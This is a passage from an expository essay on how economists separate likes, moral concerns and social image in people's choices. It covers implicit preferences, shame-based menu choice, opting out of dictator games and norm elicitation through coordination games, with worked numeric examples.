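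They assume that an implicit preference's influence depends only on which attributes the two options share and which differ. They also assume dilution, meaning that an implicit preference about gender has more influence, or at least no less, when other attributes differ along with gender. Take a woman with a Harvard PhD. An implicit preference for men has least influence when her rival is a man with a Harvard PhD, more when he has a Harvard MBA, and more again when he has a Yale MBA. Dilution doesn't rank a rival with a Harvard MBA against one with a Yale PhD, because neither comparison contains all the differences in the other. An earlier version of the paper, *Implicit Preferences Inferred from Choice* (2016), explains that mixing makes a decision less "revealing" about one's preferences.

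To put numbers on this example, suppose the manager's explicit value is 3 for any woman and 0 for any man, and he doesn't care about degrees. He has an implicit preference for men, so κ is +1. This preference has an influence of 1 when the applicants differ only in gender and 2 when their degrees also differ.

| Applicants' degrees | Woman's utility | Man's utility | He picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | the woman |
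| Different | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 | the man |

An observer who doesn't know these numbers can work back from the choices. He writes each choice as an inequality between two utilities and adds up all four. Every applicant wins once and loses once, so the explicit values cancel, and so does any implicit preference about degrees. What remains is:

4κ × (influence when degrees differ − influence when degrees match) > 0

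By the dilution assumption the bracket can't be negative, so κ must be +1. The manager has an implicit preference for men.

This result depends entirely on dilution. If implicit preferences lost influence when attributes mixed, the bracket would be negative and the same four choices would reveal an implicit preference for women. The choices also don't identify the size of the two preferences. Suppose the explicit value is 2 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the implicit influence is −1 when degrees match and 0 when they differ. Every utility in the table stays the same, but this manager explicitly prefers men and is implicitly pushed towards women when gender is the only difference. This is the same trick as with f, on a smaller scale. The choices show that mixing gender with degrees moves him towards men, but not what he would prefer without any implicit influence.

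Other explanations of inconsistent choice do not easily account for the figure 8. A manager who finds comparisons harder when more attributes differ might pay less attention to gender, but that would weaken his preference for women without reversing it. In many economic models, the weight on an attribute depends on the range or average of its values in the menu. All four of the manager's menus contain one man and one woman, so the weight on gender would be the same each time. He might also learn from the menu. If he preferred women but thought a degree more valuable when a man held it, he would make the same choices. Cunningham and de Quidt consider that far-fetched, and they are probably right for attributes as familiar as these.

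### Which circles count

The main theorem extends the adding-up argument to any set of choices. To test whether a person could have an implicit preference for men, an observer looks for a circle, or a combination of circles, in which every win for a man can be paired with a loss for a man in a comparison where gender had at least as much influence. Such a pairing contradicts an implicit preference for men, because men should do better where that preference has more influence. If the person may have implicit preferences about several attributes, the pairing has to work for all of them at once. The theorem states that a proposed set of implicit preferences fits the choices if and only if no such circle or combination exists.

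Some circles reveal less than the figure 8. Suppose a manager picks a woman with an MBA over a woman with a PhD, the woman with the PhD over a man with a PhD, and the man with the PhD over the woman with the MBA. He must have an implicit preference for men, for PhDs or for both, but these three choices don't show which. A second three-choice circle can settle this if it shows an implicit preference for men, for MBAs or for both.

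Other circles would refute the theory. Suppose the manager picks the woman with the MBA over the man with the MBA, that man over the man with the PhD, the man with the PhD over the woman with the PhD, and her over the woman with the MBA. The candidates in each comparison differ in only one attribute. The manager favors a woman once and a man once, and favors each degree once. Because each attribute has the same influence when it wins as when it loses, no combination of implicit preferences can produce this circle. The theory therefore makes predictions that could fail, even though it allows for inconsistent choices.

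### Three explanations of the same circle

Psychologists usually measure implicit attitudes without looking at choices, for instance by timing how quickly people associate words with faces, and they often think of such attitudes as unconscious. Cunningham and de Quidt instead define an implicit preference only by a pattern in people's choices, and show that three quite different kinds of decision maker produce that pattern.

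A person may follow a rule that applies only when all else is equal. The Norwegian School of Economics, for example, routinely states in its job advertisements that it prefers female applicants when qualifications are equivalent. A manager who likes to hire men but must obey such a rule will pick the woman when the candidates' qualifications are equivalent and the man when they aren't. The rule might come from his employer or from his conscience.

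Another manager cares how he appears to other people or to himself. He prefers men but wants an observer to think that he prefers women. When the applicants differ only in gender, picking the man reveals his preference. When their degrees differ too, the observer can't tell which difference explains his choice. If she was equally unsure about his views on gender and on degrees, his choice now shifts her belief about gender only 1/√2, or about 71%, as much. If his liking for men is worth 80% of the reputation he would lose by picking a man over an equally qualified woman, he will pick the woman when the degrees match and the man when they differ.

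This calculation assumes that the observer expects him to be indifferent between the applicants and doesn't suspect him of managing his reputation. Without the first assumption, adding a difference between them can make a choice more revealing. Someone who picks a man with a PhD over a woman with a Nobel Prize reveals more about his view of women than someone who picks the same man over a woman with a PhD.

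The remaining explanation is that the manager is influenced by an association he would reject if he could isolate it. In *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)*, a guide for lay readers, Cunningham (2017) argues there are plenty of reasons to think unconscious influences are strong. In the formal model, the manager gets an overall good or bad feeling about each applicant from the preconscious part of his mind, and he consciously tries to correct it without knowing where it came from. Suppose he feels better about men, believes that gender is irrelevant to the job, and has some separate reason to favour women slightly. If the applicants differ only in gender, the difference in feeling must come from gender, and he can ignore all of it. If their degrees differ as well, and he is equally unsure what he associates with each attribute, he can remove only half of his feeling about gender. The rest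 may still lead him to pick the man. This explanation fits the dilution assumption only in special cases, such as when the manager needs to correct a feeling about just one attribute.

So the circle separates the two preferences but doesn't show whether each is a like or a moral concern. If the manager follows a rule because he thinks it right, his support for women is a moral concern and his implicit preference for men is a like. If he wants to look fair, neither preference need be moral. If he is correcting an association, his judgement that gender is irrelevant may well be moral, and he may not recognise the feeling it corrects as his own preference.

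The implicit preference can also be the moral one. Suppose a restaurant serves a beef curry, a chickpea curry, a beef stew and a chickpea stew. One diner picks chickpeas when both dishes are curries or both are stews, but beef when she has to choose between a curry and a stew. Under dilution, she has an implicit preference for beef, and perhaps her conscience affects her choice most when meat is the only difference. Her cousin makes the opposite choices. He grew up on a cattle ranch, thinks it wrong to kill animals and doesn't want his family to know. He orders beef when meat is the only difference, and chickpeas when he can pass the choice off as a taste for curry or stew. His implicit preference is for chickpeas, and his reason is moral. A dieter who picks diet soda over the sugary version of the same drink, but the sugary one whenever the flavours differ, also has two preferences, and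 perhaps neither is moral.

### Giving to charity when risk is an excuse

To find such circles in real data, Cunningham and de Quidt reanalysed an experiment that Exley reported in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (2016). Exley wanted to know whether people use risk as an excuse not to give. She first found the smallest amount, X, that each participant would rather send to charity than keep 10 dollars. She then had participants choose between sure amounts and lotteries. Some lotteries paid the participant 10 dollars and others paid charity X, with seven probabilities of winning from 5% to 95%. The sure amount and the lottery could both pay the participant, both pay charity, or pay one each. In a second experiment, another participant took the place of the charity. When one option paid the participant and the other paid charity, people on average accepted more risk if the lottery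 paid them, and less if it paid charity, than they did when both options paid the same recipient.

Suppose a participant has an X of 20 dollars. At odds of 50%, she makes these choices:

- 4.50 dollars for herself over a half chance of 10 dollars for herself
- a half chance of 10 dollars for herself over 9 dollars for charity
- a half chance of 20 dollars for charity over 9 dollars for charity
- 4.50 dollars for herself over a half chance of 20 dollars for charity

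She would rather give charity 20 dollars than keep 10. If she trades at the same rate for smaller sums, she would also rather give 9 dollars than keep 4.50. Adding this comparison to her other choices creates two circles. In the first, she prefers her sure 4.50 to her own lottery, her own lottery to 9 dollars for charity, and those 9 dollars to her sure 4.50. In the second, charity's lottery replaces her own. She chooses charity when both amounts are certain, but chooses herself when either side is risky. An implicit taste for risk could explain the first circle and an implicit taste for safety could explain the second, but only an implicit preference for herself explains both.

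Cunningham and de Quidt looked for this pattern among the 86 participants whose answers gave a usable value of X. Each participant faced seven sets of odds, and the pattern appeared in 18.1% of the 602 cases, compared with 8.3% in a simulation of people who chose at random. Cunningham and de Quidt classified the 44 participants (51%) who showed it at least once as implicitly selfish.

The 51% is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who chose at random would have about a 45% chance of showing the pattern at least once in seven independent tries. Better evidence is that 33 people showed it two or more times, compared with the roughly nine people expected if everyone chose at random.

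The evidence on risk is weaker. Circles that revealed an implicit preference for safety appeared in 10.3% of cases, which is hard to distinguish from the 8.3% expected by chance. Twenty-six people showed at least one circle favouring safety and none favouring risk, 13 showed the reverse, and eight showed both kinds.

A more serious difficulty is that Exley never asked participants to choose between smaller sure amounts for charity and for themselves. Cunningham and de Quidt inferred that choice from X, using Exley's assumption that people trade at a constant rate. They acknowledge that without the inferred choice there is no circle, because a participant who ranks her own money above charity's at these amounts would make the same four choices. The design also couldn't detect implicit generosity, since the inferred choice always favours charity. So the data can show that some people are implicitly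 selfish, but not that implicit selfishness is more common than implicit generosity.

Exley also gave participants a separate task in which they could avoid learning how a potentially selfish choice would affect someone else. The implicitly selfish were about 17 percentage points more likely to exploit this, which gives the classification some support, though the difference is significant only at the 10% level. The data don't show why participants favor charity when they have no excuse not to give. They may think they ought to give, or they may want to avoid looking selfish. Researchers can test the second motive by varying whether anyone is watching.

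### Welfare payments and race

Cunningham and de Quidt also apply their theory to ratings and amounts of money, as long as people assess two options side by side. In *Working Twice as Hard to Get Half as Far* (2013), DeSante showed a representative sample of Americans two made-up welfare applications and asked them to divide up to 1,500 dollars between the applicants. Any money left over would go towards reducing the government deficit. The applicants were named Latoya and Keisha, or Laurie and Emily, to suggest their race. Some participants also saw an assessment of how hard each applicant worked.

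In the reanalysis, 753 people each assessed only one pair of applicants, so no individual's choices could go in a circle. Cunningham and de Quidt compared average awards instead. They assumed that implicit racial preferences have more influence when both applicants are of the same race, because many other features the two share could then explain a high or low award. If people implicitly favour white applicants, any applicant should receive more when paired with a white applicant than with a Black one.

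Five of the six comparisons went in that direction. Only one was significant by itself, but the average difference of 34 dollars was highly significant. A joint test of all six was less decisive, with a p-value of 0.08.

The estimates for people who saw no assessment of work ethic show a reversal like the hiring manager's. When one applicant was Black and the other white, the Black applicant received about 595 dollars and the white applicant about 551. Each applicant received about 559 dollars when both were Black and about 586 when both were white. People favoured the Black applicant by 44 dollars in a direct comparison, but white applicants by 27 dollars across separate pairs. The gap shifted by 71 dollars between the two kinds of comparison (p = 0.02). Among people who saw the assessments, it shifted by 66 dollars (p = 0.08).

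The names may have suggested social class as well as race, so part of the effect could reflect an implicit preference about class. The 44 dollars people gave the Black applicant in direct comparisons could reflect a belief in fairness, sympathy, or a wish not to seem racist.

Averages also can't show that any one person holds both preferences. The problem is worse for choices between options, because a group's choices can go in circles even when every member is consistent, as in voting. A person with a consistent ranking can make at most three of the hiring manager's four choices. If different people make each choice, an observer can be sure somebody is inconsistent only when people make those choices, on average across the four, more than three quarters of the time. The same problem arises when developers pool many people's judgements to train a language model.

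### Choosing what one can justify

Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni's *Rationalization* (2013) explains inconsistent choices by a person's need to justify them. The person has a true preference and a set of rationales, and picks the option she likes most among those that at least one rationale supports. Suppose the hiring manager truly prefers men and has two rationales. One ranks PhDs above MBAs, the other ranks MBAs above PhDs, and both favour the woman when degrees are equal. He can use the first to justify choosing a man with a PhD over a woman with an MBA, and the second to justify choosing a man with an MBA over a woman with a PhD. When the degrees are equal, he has to choose the woman, so his choices form the figure 8.

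Models of this kind treat each option as a single item, not a set of attributes. They need fewer assumptions than Cunningham and de Quidt's theory and make clear predictions for menus of three or more options, where its explanations diverge. But if an observer sees only choices between pairs, a circle reveals little about what the person wanted, only that something constrained her. Cunningham and de Quidt attach the preference to gender, so they can also predict how the manager will treat applicants he hasn't met.

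Rationalization comes closer to labelling, since it distinguishes what a person wants from what she can defend. That isn't quite the distinction between likes and moral concerns, because the manager's rationales may be excuses he doesn't believe, and what a person truly wants may include doing right.

### People who stay consistent

The manager's choices can stop going in a circle even if both of his preferences stay the same. Suppose he also values a PhD at 1.5. When a woman with a PhD competes against a man with an MBA, her utility is now 3 + 1.5 − 2 = 2.5 and the man's is still 2, so the manager picks her. His other three choices don't change. He now ranks the woman with the PhD first, then the man with the PhD, then the woman with the MBA, then the man with the MBA. A manager with no implicit preference, who puts the degree first and favours women when degrees are equal, would make the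 same choices. For this reason, Cunningham and de Quidt recommend studying choices between options that people find about equally attractive.

People may also remember earlier choices and keep later ones consistent with them. Experimenters can make this less likely by spreading the choices out or putting other tasks between them, but a manager who knows that someone is checking for bias can still choose carefully.

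Even ideal menus can't separate liking from moral concern in someone whose moral concern has the same weight in every comparison. The woman with a liking of +1 for steak and a moral concern of −3 may refuse meat just as firmly when the dishes also differ in sauce, price or cuisine, and her choices then reveal only the total of the two. Choices go in circles when a person's moral concern weakens as the comparison becomes harder to read, so circles can't reveal a concern that stays constant. In Exley's data, 17 of the 86 participants showed no circles at any odds. Some of them may have given because they thought it right and others because they enjoyed it, and their choices fit both explanations equally well.

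## Choosing in private and choosing while observed

A person whose choices never go in a circle may still choose differently when someone is watching. A woman who gives a stranger half her money only because the stranger will know what she did would be glad to avoid the decision, while a woman who wants the stranger to have the money has no reason to avoid it. In *Ashamed to be selfish*, Dillenberger and Sadowski (2012) build a theory of choice on this difference. In their model, a person first picks a set of options, called a menu, in private. She then picks one option from the menu while being watched by the recipient, who is affected by the choice but has no say in it. The recipient knows which options she had but not that she chose the menu herself.

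Suppose there are two ways to divide some money. Under a, she gets 10 dollars and the recipient gets nothing. Under b, each gets 5. Ruth privately values a at 10 and b at 6, and she would feel shame worth 5 if she took a when b was available. Clara privately values a at 4 and b at 6. Judith has the same private values as Ruth, but her shame is only 3. A menu is worth as much to each woman as the best she can do with it, after subtracting any shame:

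| | Value of {a} | Value of {b} | Value of {a, b} | Her choice from {a, b} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 6 | 6 | b |
| Clara | 4 | 6 | 6 | b |
| Judith | 10 | 6 | 7 | a |

Ruth and Clara both share equally in public, so an observer who saw only that choice could not tell them apart. In private, they choose different menus. Ruth prefers {a} to {a, b} because she can keep the money without shame when it is her only option. Clara prefers {a, b} to {a} because she wants to be able to share.

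### What the menus identify

The general formula for the value of a menu A is:

U(A) = the maximum, over options x in A, of u(x) − g(x, φ*)

Here u(x) is the private value of x, φ ranks options by how fair the person considers them, and φ* is the fairness of the fairest option in A. The function g is the shame of choosing x when an option with fairness φ* was available, and it is zero if x is the fairest option.

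Each part of the formula corresponds to a different comparison between menus. Menus with a single option reveal the private ranking, since nobody can feel ashamed of passing over an option she didn't have. The norm shows up when an extra option makes a menu worse. If Ruth prefers {a} to {a, b}, she must consider b fairer than a. The size of the shame is the amount by which the extra option lowers the menu's value. If Judith finds {a, b} as good as being given 7 dollars without a choice while the recipient gets nothing, and she privately values that outcome at 7, her shame is 3. Ruth's shame is harder to measure with these two options because she gives in and shares, so her choices would be the same whether her shame was 5 or 50.

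Clara already prefers the fairer option in private, so her choices don't show what norm she holds, if any. She may think sharing is the only decent thing to do, or she may have no view about it.

An earlier version, Dillenberger and Sadowski (2009), assumed that in private people care only about their own money. The published version drops this, which is what allows it to describe Clara. The 2009 version derives the formula from a few axioms, or conditions on a person's preferences:

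- If she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, adding B's options to A never makes A better. And if those options do harm when the menu also contains some others, they do harm without the others too.
- How fair she considers an option doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. As a result, only the fairest option causes shame.
- An option that gives one person more and the other no less is fairer.
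- Enough extra money for one person can always make up, in fairness, for a loss to the other.

The third axiom is the most questionable, since it ranks 10 dollars for her and 6 for the recipient as fairer than 5 each. Dillenberger and Sadowski reply that people who object suspect that a more even split must exist, such as 8 each. They think the objection fails if there really are only two options.

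With two further axioms, shame becomes a simple difference, φ* − φ(x). The value of the menu is the highest available u(x) + φ(x), minus φ*. She loses the same φ* whatever she chooses, so her public choices depend only on u(x) + φ(x) and match those of an altruist who gets φ(x) from the recipient's good fortune. Under the other axioms, this is the only case in which an observer who sees only public choices can't tell shame from altruism. In other cases, a woman might keep all 10 dollars when the only alternative is to give 2, but give 2 once an equal split is also on the menu, because the equal split makes keeping everything more shameful. Simple altruism can't explain that reversal. Dillenberger and Sadowski suggest that charities may exploit the effect when they include a large sum in a list of suggested donations.

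A last axiom makes fairness the product of two numbers, one for each person's payoff. The fairest option is then the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of what two bargainers gain. Suppose a woman privately values only her own dollars, measures fairness by multiplying the two payoffs, and feels shame equal to half the shortfall from the fairest division's score. She has to divide 10 dollars in public. The fairest division is 5 dollars each, which scores 25. She does best by keeping 6 and giving 4, which scores 24 and causes her shame equivalent to losing 50 cents, so the game is worth 5.50 to her. Although she gives away 4 dollars when observed, in private she would accept any amount above 5.50 to skip the game and leave the other person with nothing.

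### Paying to avoid the choice

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, had already found people who behave like this. They recruited 80 students at Carnegie Mellon University and gave half of them 10 dollars each to divide with an anonymous partner. After these 40 wrote down their decisions, but before their partners heard about the game, the experimenters offered each divider 9 dollars to leave. If they left, their partners would get nothing and never learn about the game.

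Preferences about money alone can't easily explain leaving. A selfish person would rather keep all 10 dollars, and a person who cares about her partner would rather keep 9 and give 1. But 11 of the 40 left. Nine of them had planned to give something, so they behaved like Ruth. The other two had planned to keep everything and gave up a dollar so that their partners wouldn't find out, as someone like Judith might.

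About 18 of the 27 students who had planned to give stayed. If people cared only about their own money in private, all 27 should have left, because anyone who gives a dollar or more keeps at most $9. Some may have stuck to a decision they had already made, but the result is a good reason to let the private ranking include concern for others, as the published theory does.

The students might also have left to escape responsibility for their partners, or because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. A second study tested these explanations with a private version of the game, in which partners received any gift as part of their pay for another task and never learned where it came from. If students had left to escape responsibility, they should have left this game too. Only one student did (out of 24, according to Dillenberger and Sadowski), while about a third left the ordinary game,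 as before. Dana and colleagues conclude that much giving comes from a desire not to violate the recipient's expectations.

They compare this to an older field experiment by the psychologist Samuel Gaertner. A caller whose voice suggested that he was Black told white liberals and conservatives that he had dialled a wrong number with his last dime, and asked them to call a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely to help if he managed to ask, but also more likely to hang up before he could. Gaertner concluded that they were more concerned not to appear racist.

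Other evidence is less consistent. Dana and colleagues found almost no relation between how much students had planned to give and whether they left the game. According to Dillenberger and Sadowski, two other teams found that the most generous people were the most eager to avoid the game, and in one of those experiments the average price for leaving was 82% of the money at stake. In *Giving in Dictator Games*, Koch and Normann (2006) compared an ordinary anonymous game with one whose recipients didn't know they were in an experiment. Dillenberger and Sadowski cite this work as evidence against their own view that observation drives giving.

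Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier applied the idea of avoidance to door-to-door fundraising in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012). A person who knows that a fundraiser is coming can decide whether to be at home. She has a reason to stay in if she enjoys giving to the charity, and a reason to go out if she gives only because it is hard to refuse someone at the door. She might give the same amount from either motive, so her earlier decision about being at home separates altruism from social pressure.

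### Pride as well as shame

Someone who gives when she could have refused may feel proud of it, but in Dillenberger and Sadowski's theory, an option that a person doesn't choose can only make her feel worse. Saruya and Yagasaki (2025), in *Norms and Emotions*, include both shame and pride. They assume that a person compares her choice with what she believes most people would choose from the same menu. If her choice seems less admirable than theirs, she feels shame equal to the difference. If it seems more admirable, she feels pride equal to the difference multiplied by a number β, which is below 1 for people who mind shame more than they enjoy pride.

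Suppose Ruth thinks sharing is more admirable than keeping everything, by 5, and her β is 0.5. Her choice from {a, b} now depends on what she believes other people do:

| She believes most people | Value of keeping 10 | Value of sharing | Her choice | Value of {a} alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep everything | 10 | 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 | keep | 10 |
| share | 10 − 5 = 5 | 6 | share | 10 |

If she learns that most people share, she will share too, but she will also start avoiding the choice when she can. Saruya and Yagasaki cite a laboratory experiment in which David Klinowski found this pattern. People who had already agreed to take part gave more after hearing that others had made large donations, but people who heard this before deciding were less likely to take part.

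Pride also leads to a new prediction about Clara. If she believes that most people keep everything, sharing is worth 8.5 to her when she chooses from {a, b}, but only 6 when it is her only option. She therefore prefers to have the option of keeping the money, even though she will not use it. The first of the axioms above rules this out. Saruya and Yagasaki take such a preference to reveal both pride and what she believes is normal behaviour, whether or not she is right. This inference could be wrong, since a person who likes to make her own decisions would also want the extra option.

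The evidence so far suggests that shame is the stronger of the two. Saruya and Yagasaki cite a study in which people who hadn't voted avoided a survey about voting, while voters made no special effort to take part and say they had voted.

### Convictions that hold in private

These menus separate what a person wants in private from the effect of being observed. Some people follow their consciences when nobody is looking, so this doesn't separate likes from moral concerns. Saruya and Yagasaki acknowledge that private utility, as they define it, may include altruism, the pleasure of giving and any moral concern that doesn't depend on a person's image.

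Clara's private values of 4 for a and 6 for b may reflect only what she likes, with no moral view about either. Or she may like a at 10 and b at 5, but have a moral concern of −6 about keeping everything (a) and +1 about sharing (b). The totals are the same, so neither her private nor her public choices distinguish the two cases.

The same problem arises with the woman who likes steak but objects to killing animals. If she orders lentils even when she eats alone, the formula includes her refusal in her private ranking, along with her dislike of olives. It would attribute shame and a norm to a man who enjoys steak and sees nothing wrong with it, but orders lentils when he dines with vegetarian friends. So the formula treats the woman's moral conviction as an ordinary preference, and the part that sounds moral describes a man who has no objection to meat.

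Dillenberger and Sadowski use "shame" in a narrow sense that excludes guilt, which a person can feel in private. They also suggest that because the norm matters only under observation, it should reflect what a person expects the recipient to consider fair. A norm inferred from her menus may therefore be a rule she follows to avoid disapproval, not one she believes in. To find out, we would have to ask her or observe her when she is certain that nobody will know. In the second case, a strong conviction would again look like a private taste.

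### Norma, who always feels responsible

The method also assumes that choosing a menu in private causes no guilt or shame. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) use an example from the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin to show what happens if this is false. Norma has to divide some money with a friend. She would love someone else to give her all of it, but she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she always divides the money equally. If we offer her a menu whose only option is to keep everything, she turns it down, because choosing that menu would also make her responsible.

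Suppose Norma has the same numbers as Ruth: 10 for keeping everything, 6 for sharing and 5 for the bad feeling. Ruth avoids the bad feeling by privately choosing {a}. Norma would still feel bad because {a, b} was available, so choosing {a} is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to her. She therefore keeps {a, b} and shares, which is worth 6. Her choices match Clara's at both stages, and an observer will conclude that she wants to share. But she would be better off by 4 if someone gave her the 10 dollars without offering her a choice.

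The two studies by Dana and colleagues can't rule out people like Norma. She would share in both the ordinary game and the private one, and leave neither. Some of the students who stayed may have cared about their partners, and others may have felt that leaving was just another way of giving them nothing.

Adding more stages doesn't help. We could let Norma choose between menus of menus, to see whether the choice of a menu affects her feelings, but she may also have feelings about that earlier choice. Bernheim and colleagues prove that however many stages an experiment has, any private ranking can fit the choices if we suitably adjust the feelings we attribute to each stage. The function f from the steak example works in a similar way. To identify the private ranking, we have to assume that some stage causes no feelings of its own, and choices from the stages we have observed can't test that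 assumption.

There is some evidence that how people feel about an outcome often depends on whether they chose it. In surveys by Bernheim and colleagues, people expected to feel worse about missing a charity's request if they had avoided it on purpose than if circumstances had kept them away. This matters for studies that use what people would pay to avoid being asked as a measure of how much worse off being asked makes them. If a woman would pay 3 dollars to avoid a fundraiser, such studies infer that his visit makes her 3 dollars worse off. But paying to avoid him may make her feel guilty, and knowing that she could have avoided him may make her enjoy giving less. The inference is right only if these two effects happen to cancel.

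### Asking about feelings

As a remedy, Bernheim and colleagues propose combining choices with reports of feelings. They first ask people how each option would make them feel, then use their choices to estimate how much each feeling matters to them. These weights let them evaluate an outcome that nobody chose, such as receiving money from a third party. If Norma's choices show that she puts a large negative weight on guilt, and she reports guilt only when she makes the decision herself, they will estimate that she prefers to receive all the money from someone else, which her choices alone could not have revealed.

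An online test of the method had 2,740 participants. In some tasks, participants chose between two ways of dividing money with a partner. In others, a computer made the division, or participants could quietly opt out before choosing. Participants reported seven reactions to each outcome: guilt, pride, happiness, financial satisfaction, overall satisfaction, a sense of fairness and a sense of unfairness. Happiness and satisfaction didn't fully predict choices, since other reactions still improved the predictions.

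Bernheim and colleagues estimate that participants were better off with any given division when the computer chose it without showing them the alternative than when they chose it themselves. The difference was larger for unequal divisions. People's choices therefore overstate how much they want an equal division, and in some cases a person who chooses one would be better off if somebody imposed the unequal one. In the February 2024 version, participants felt prouder when they chose the fairer division themselves, but they were still happier and more satisfied when the computer chose it.

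In the opt-out tasks, the option to share and the option to opt out each made the other less attractive. Being able to opt out usually had the larger effect, so the price people put on avoiding the choice understated how much they benefited from an opportunity to share.

With the remedy, researchers can name the components, which they can't do with menus. A large weight on guilt in a person's choices is better evidence of moral concern than a preference for a smaller menu, but guilt can also come from fear of disapproval. The method also replaces the assumption about menus with two others, that the questions cover all the feelings that matter and that a feeling carries the same weight whether a computer or the person decides. Bernheim and colleagues checked both as far as they could, and found that the relation between feelings and choices was stable across different kinds of decision, including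 the opt-out tasks.

The assumption that people care only about their own experiences is harder to defend. Bernheim and colleagues note that it excludes anything a person never finds out about. Reported feelings would also not include Sen's commitment, in which someone acts against a wrong without feeling any worse for knowing about it. They would not include the complaint of the woman whose friend passes off real steak as cultured meat, either. If she never learns the truth, she enjoys her dinner without guilt, and the deception would count as a benefit to her under this method.

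## Measuring each dimension separately and then fitting its weight

Bernheim and colleagues asked people how guilty or proud each option would make them feel, and used their choices only to estimate how much those feelings counted. The same two steps work with other measurements. A researcher first scores every option on each evaluative dimension, meaning each distinct way of judging it, such as how tasty or how right it is. The scores come from questionnaires, prices or other people's opinions, not from the choices he wants to explain. He then looks for the weights that make the scores fit the choices best:

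U(x) = (weight on taste) × taste(x) + (weight on rightness) × rightness(x)

Suppose the woman who objects to killing animals rates steak 2 points tastier than lentils but 3 points worse morally. Her total utility for steak is −2, so twice the weight on taste minus three times the weight on rightness must equal −2. Many pairs of weights fit, including 0.5 and 1 or 2 and 2. The restaurant then adds a mushroom risotto, which she rates 2 points tastier than lentils and morally no different. She picks it over lentils 73% of the time, which implies a total utility of +1. Only taste contributes to that total, so the weight on taste must be 0.5. The weight on rightness is therefore 1, which gives her a liking of +1 for steak and a moral concern of −3.

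With scores, each new dish adds a total but no unknowns, so two dishes are enough to find the weights and a third can show that the formula is wrong. Fixed scores also prevent anyone from shifting value between liking and moral concern one dish at a time, as the function f did. The researcher knows which score measures liking because she knows which questions were about taste. But if the person being studied rates steak as less tasty than she finds it because she feels guilty about enjoying it, both weights will be wrong.

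### When the scores rise and fall together

Even accurate scores don't help if they move in step. Suppose another diner rates steak 2 points below lentils in both taste and rightness, and chicken 1 point below in both. The total for each dish is then its score multiplied by the sum of the two weights. Her orders show that the sum is 1 but not how it divides. If the restaurant offers cultured steak, which she rates 2 points below lentils in taste and equal in rightness, the possible weights give different forecasts of how often she would choose each dish over lentils:

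| Weight on taste | Weight on rightness | Steak | Chicken | Cultured steak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12% | 27% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12% | 27% | 27% |
| 0 | 1 | 12% | 27% | 50% |

Real scores seldom match this closely, so the weights are usually just imprecise. In an ordinary linear regression on two scores with a correlation of r, the standard error of each weight is 1/√(1 − r²) times as large as it would be with unrelated scores. To reach the same precision, the researcher needs about ten times as many choices when the correlation is 0.95, and about fifty times as many when it is 0.99. The logit rule behaves similarly. Adding a few dishes that break the pattern improves precision more than observing hundreds of extra dinners from the old menu.

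Measurement error makes this worse. If the rightness scores are noisy and the taste scores are not, the taste scores partly stand in for rightness, so the weight fitted to taste includes some of the effect of rightness.

### Paying people to guess what others think

Economists can measure an option's payoff in money, but they have no equally simple measure of its rightness. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber measured it by paying people to match each other's ratings. They asked 199 people at three American universities to read about a game and rate every possible action on a four-point scale, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They then drew one action at random and paid a bonus of 5 or 10 dollars to everyone whose rating matched the most common one in the session. Even a rater who saw nothing wrong with keeping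 all the money would do best to give the rating she expected from the others. They left out a neutral category because raters might have converged on it for reasons unrelated to the norm.

They converted the ratings to −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and took the average for each action as its norm score, N. Other people then played the games for money. The utility of an action a is:

u(a) = V(the chooser's money) + γ × N(a)

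V is the value of the money and γ is how much the chooser cares about acting appropriately.

In one game, the chooser starts with 10 dollars and can give any of it away. In the other, both players start with 5 dollars and the chooser can give or take. The possible final divisions are the same, but raters judged taking more harshly than failing to give:

| Final division (chooser, other) | Average rating, chooser starts with $10 | Average rating, each starts with $5 |
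|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Suppose a dollar is worth 1 to a chooser and her γ is 2.85. In the first game, keeping everything is worth 10 − 2.28 = 7.72 and an equal split is worth 5 + 2.48 = 7.48, so she keeps the money. In the second, taking everything is worth 7.44 and an equal split is worth 7.65, so she splits the money equally. A theory in which she cares only about who ends up with what can't explain why her choice changes.

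Krupka and Weber used the ratings to predict that more people would divide the money equally in the second game, and that a larger share of the rest would take all of it. They report that differences in norms account for nearly all the changes in behaviour across the games they studied, including older ones such as Dana and colleagues' game, which students could pay to leave. The estimated weights were also fairly stable. In several experiments, people were willing to give up roughly 5 dollars to act appropriately instead of inappropriately.

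The second game also helps with scores that move together. In the first game, the chooser's money and the average rating have a correlation of −0.96 across the six divisions in the table. A researcher with data from that game alone could hardly tell a weak concern for norms from a weak interest in money. The second game changes who starts with the money, which alters the ratings but not the payoffs.

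The method measures a norm, meaning a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow, rather than what any rater thinks is right. The payments encourage raters to set their own opinions aside. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) collected separate ratings from choosers, recipients and people with no stake in the game, and found that the ratings were stable across the three groups. This is good evidence that raters report a shared judgement and not their own interests, but it also confirms that the score is a poor measure of any individual's conscience.

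An average can also hide disagreement. In the first game, 43% of Krupka and Weber's raters called giving away all 10 dollars very appropriate and 26% called it very inappropriate. The average rating of 0.18 suggests mild approval, but only 18% of the raters expressed that view.

If the woman in the restaurant lives among people who see nothing wrong with steak, steak and lentils will have the same norm score. No weight on that score can explain why she refuses steak, so the fit will attribute her objection to taste.

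### Separating altruism from following norms

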